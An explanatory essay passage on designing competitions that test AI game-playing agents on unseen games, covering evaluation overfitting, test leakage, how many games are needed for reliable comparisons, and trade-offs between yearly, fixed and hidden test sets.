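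Ying and colleagues, who built the AI GameStore, would rather sample games according to how likely people are to create them and pass them on, because a purely mathematical weighting favours games that nobody would build or enjoy. Games that people enjoy are the better sample for comparing agents with humans, but they are a poor test of whether an agent can cope with arbitrary rules.

### When does preparation become overfitting?

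Also in 2011, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues examined what goes wrong when the sample is a single familiar task, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They call the overfitting described earlier *evaluation overfitting* and the range of situations that a test is supposed to represent the *target distribution*. In an extreme case, a program for the standard task Mountain Car would have the best solution built in and would beat every program that learns.

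They distinguish overfitting from *fitting*, which means adapting a method to the target distribution at the expense of everything outside it. A designer ought to fit a method in this way. A program that plays only VGDL games has overfitted if its author presents it as a general game player, but not if it was meant only for VGDL games.

Whiteson and colleagues also showed that varied tests can reveal a strength that a single task would miss. They made variants of three standard tasks in which the range of the agent's readings varied unpredictably. One learning program estimated the range as it ran, another used a range wide enough for every variant, and a third was given the correct range in advance. On 100 new variants of each task, the adaptive program clearly beat the one with the fixed wide range and roughly matched the one given the correct range. On a single known task, the designer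 could have set the range by hand, so adapting would not have helped.

Such tests can be open or secret. In an open test, designers know the distribution and can practise on as many samples as they like, much as they can with Procgen's level generators. In a secret test, such as GVGAI, they see only a few samples. Whiteson and colleagues thought secrecy gave the best protection but needed a trusted third party, and was probably feasible only for one-off events such as competitions.

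### What the contests gained

In 2016, Perez-Liebana and colleagues wrote that GVGAI left "very little room for game-dependent heuristics". The results support this claim for heuristics written for individual games. The 2014 entry that had rules for particular published games finished below the random agent on the secret games.

Another gain is that all entrants face the same games at the same time and under the same conditions. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, consider this the main strength of competitions. A task can be new to thousands of entries if they are all tested on it at once, whereas a published test is new only to the first models that take it. The researchers did this work at Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts such competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

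The Kaggle team bases its argument more on leakage than on repeated tuning. It cites studies of image classifiers that kept nearly the same ranking on brand-new data, even though researchers had reused one test set for years. Language models differ because their training data may have included the test. Every major model the team had tried contained detailed information about the contents of the team's standard test datasets.

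New tasks can also leak clues to their answers. In a Kaggle contest to find alien signals in radio data, the organisers inserted artificial signals computed at a lower numerical precision than the background. This left a tiny statistical difference that was enough to identify the signals without recognising them. A game generator can leave similar clues, such as a coin that is always at the far right. Sculley and colleagues argue that a large field of entrants finds such flaws quickly, but a contest with two entries lacks that protection.

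Schaul and colleagues had hoped to compare all kinds of agents on one scale. Each agent would have a fixed total time and choose when to stop practising and start playing for its score, so a planner could skip practice. GVGAI kept planners and learners in separate tracks, and its common protocol applied only within each track.

The contests also produced a library of games that researchers still use, including for EMPA and for tests of language models. According to Perez-Liebana and colleagues, students at the IT University of Copenhagen designed VGDL games as coursework, and the organisers used some of their harder puzzles in the planning track's training and validation sets. Some students' agents also led to publications. The work on planning in larger units, such as going to a door, began as a master's thesis.

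### Entrants can prepare for the format

Hidden games still share a screen, a set of actions and a group of designers. Perez-Liebana and colleagues acknowledge that what agents try to learn reflects what their developers know about existing games, for example that some sprites are harmful and others are worth collecting. A new game may depend on something the developers didn't think to have their agents look for.

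The ARC Prize Foundation's static puzzles had a similar weakness, because the private ones resembled the public ones. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, cannot say how much this has raised scores. The winner of their 2025 contest relied heavily on artificially generated training data. This alone does not prove overfitting, and the winner still scored only 24 percent.

One could reply that this is legitimate as long as nobody claims more than the contest tested. But for a claim about unfamiliar kinds of game, the relevant sample size is the number of formats, so ten VGDL games count as one because they share a format.

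Organisers can also vary the format. Schaul and colleagues suggested separate competitions based on different game languages. Whiteson and colleagues proposed drawing a new distribution of tasks for each round, then several tasks from it, though they warned that this might require too many trials. The ARC Prize Foundation changed from puzzles to games in 2026, its first major change of format since 2019. These changes make preparation harder, but they also make new scores harder to compare with old ones.

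### Are ten games enough?

Suppose an agent's win rate varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 0.35. This is plausible, since an agent that won every play of 40 percent of the games and lost every play of the rest would have a standard deviation of 0.49. The standard error of its mean win rate over *n* games is then 0.35/√*n*, which is 0.11 for ten games and 0.035 for 100. If the agent wins 40 percent of its plays on ten games, its true average over all games of that kind could be from about 18 to 62 percent.

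Playing the same games more often hardly reduces the standard error. GVGAI's planning agents played each test game 50 times, which already averaged out most of the luck within a game. If all levels of a game are equally hard, doubling the plays would reduce the standard error only from 0.112 to 0.111. Adding ten games would reduce it to 0.079.

A contest can show which of two agents is better without an accurate estimate of either one's true average, because both play the same games, and games that are hard for one are often hard for the other. If their win rates have a correlation of 0.8 across games, the standard error of the difference over ten games is 7 percentage points, compared with 16 if each agent had its own ten games. A lead of 15 percentage points is therefore fairly good evidence when the games are shared but very weak evidence when they are not. Schaul and colleagues said in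 2011 that agents tested on only a few games must play the same ones.

Researchers can also count the games in which one agent beats the other, as Whiteson and colleagues suggest. This avoids averaging scores from games that award points on different scales. But with ten games, one agent has to beat the other in nine for the result to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. With 100 games, 61 would be enough.

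Other contests have used even fewer games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the ARC-AGI-3 preview, where three private games decided the final ranking. Each game had eight to ten levels, but levels of the same game share many rules, so they provide less information than the same number of separate games.

Results from several contests can partly make up for this, as YOLOBOT's repeated wins on new sets of games did. Even 100 games may not be enough to separate agents with similar scores, as the AI GameStore found with its top six models.

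### Comparing one year with another

The winner of GVGAI's first contest of 2015 won 63.8 percent of its plays, and the winner of the second won 35.8 percent. Under the assumptions above, two equally good agents could easily differ by that much just because they played different sets of ten games.

The ARC Prize had a larger drop. Its best private score fell from 53.5 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025, after the foundation replaced the puzzles with harder ones. The ARChitects, the team that won in 2024, came second in 2025 with a much improved system that scored 16.5 percent.

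Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, analyse GVGAI and Atari results with a method from educational testing that treats games like exam questions. The chance that an agent of ability *θ* succeeds at a game of difficulty *b* is

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

where *a* is the game's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates stronger agents from weaker ones. With *a* = 1, an agent of ability 1 succeeds 73 percent of the time at a game of difficulty 0 and 27 percent of the time at a game of difficulty 2. The agent is the same in both cases, and only the game is harder.

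The formula also shows why separate contests are hard to compare. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty in a contest leaves the predicted results unchanged. So if two contests have no agent or game in common, their results cannot show whether one had stronger agents or easier games. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo also warn that their measures can change when the set of agents or games changes.

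GVGAI's sample planner provides a baseline for comparing contests that used different games. The winner's lead over it grew from about 20 percentage points in 2014 to 27 in the last contest of 2015, but each contest used ten games, so the choice of games could account for the change. The comparison would also be misleading if one set of games happened to suit the sample planner's search method.

A better method is to run old winners alongside new entries, as the ViZDoom organisers did in 2017. Organisers can also keep an old test going, as the ARC Prize Foundation did when it committed to continuing its contest on the 2025 puzzles through 2026, alongside the new games. Sculley and colleagues accept that results will become outdated, and would treat each as a snapshot that later studies can combine with others.

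### Who makes the games, and who enters?

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that it had to hire eleven game developers to produce ARC-AGI-3's 135 games. He had underestimated the work of recruiting people, checking their games and dismissing developers who didn't work out. According to the foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3*, thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. Ten people tested each game, for a total of at least 1,350 trials, not counting rejected games.

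Language models have made programming games much less work, and the AI GameStore needs only about half an hour per game. In their 2025 proposal for testing world models, Ying and colleagues recommend altering the rules or goals of existing games, because inventing every game from scratch takes so much labour. Schaul and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2011, which was to break Super Mario Bros. into parts, such as its physics and its enemies' behaviour, and recombine them. These methods save work, but the results may be less novel than what a studio produces.

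Stephenson and colleagues proposed a format for Ludii that takes less work, in which organisers choose games from a public library without telling entrants which ones. This can work if the library is too large for anyone to prepare for every game. It offers less protection against a language model trained on the whole library.

Even well-made games may attract few entrants. GVGAI's 2018 learning track had two entries, both from one group, so its ranking was almost no evidence of which learning methods were best. By contrast, the ARC Prize, which offers large cash prizes, attracted 1,455 teams in 2025. A small field matters less for measuring how well a particular agent plays hidden games, because its win rate is just as informative with two entrants as with fifty. Organisers can also add sample agents and past winners for comparison.

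The winner of a large field is likely to have been lucky. If 50 equally good agents played the same ten games, with the variation and correlation assumed above, the top one would score about 11 percentage points above the field's average through luck alone. It would probably lose that lead on the next ten games.

### Yearly games, fixed benchmarks and hidden sets

Organisers who don't want to make new games every year can publish one set for good or keep one set secret.

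| | New games each year | Fixed public benchmark | Permanently hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | New games and tests every year | Low after the first release | High at first, then the cost of secure testing |
| Leakage | Low if entries run offline | High, since anyone can train on the games | Low at first, but the risk grows with use |
| Comparing years | Weak without repeated agents or games | Easy, but later agents may know the games | Good while the games stay secret |
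| Reproducing results | Possible once the games are public | Open to anyone | Only possible with the organisers' help |

Removing names from a public benchmark doesn't solve leakage. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* hides the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers from its agents, but acknowledges that a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves.

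A hidden set avoids this for a while and makes progress easy to track. The best score on the private test set of ARC-AGI-1 rose from about 20 percent in 2020 to 53.5 percent in 2024. Whiteson and colleagues had doubted that anyone could keep a test secret long enough to make such comparisons.

How long a set of games stays hidden depends on which systems are tested on it. Sculley and colleagues would treat a test as leaked once anyone sends it to a model over the internet. By that rule, the 55 ARC-AGI-3 games used for commercial models leaked in March 2026, on the first day of testing, while the 55 used in the offline competition are still secret. The rule is strict, since a company that receives a game may never train on it, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

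Companies rarely hand over their best models, so a contest run entirely offline leaves out the strongest agents. It also has a deadline, so a model released a month later has to wait for the next edition, whereas the foundation can test a new model on its hidden games on the day of release. Sculley and colleagues respond to complaints about deadlines by noting that combining the entries to a Kaggle contest rarely improves much on the best one. This suggests that the entrants had found most of what was possible at the time, but it doesn't answer the complaint for methods invented later.

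Hidden sets also become less useful once agents master them. Scores on ARC-AGI-3's commercial test set rose from below 1 percent to above 97 percent in eight months, so it stayed useful no longer than a yearly set would have. It now reveals little about differences between the leading models with their best settings.

Some researchers combine the formats. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) publish all their tasks so that others can repeat their experiments, but test outside submissions on 50 rules that only they have seen. If a system does much better on the public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty, its developers may have tuned it to the public ones.

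A yearly contest could do something similar by holding back part of each set. With 100 new games, for example, organisers could publish 80 after the contest and reuse the other 20 the following year, provided they kept those 20 offline until then. Under the earlier assumptions, a comparison between an old and a new agent on the 20 games would have a standard error of 0.05, which is small enough to detect an improvement of about 10 percentage points.
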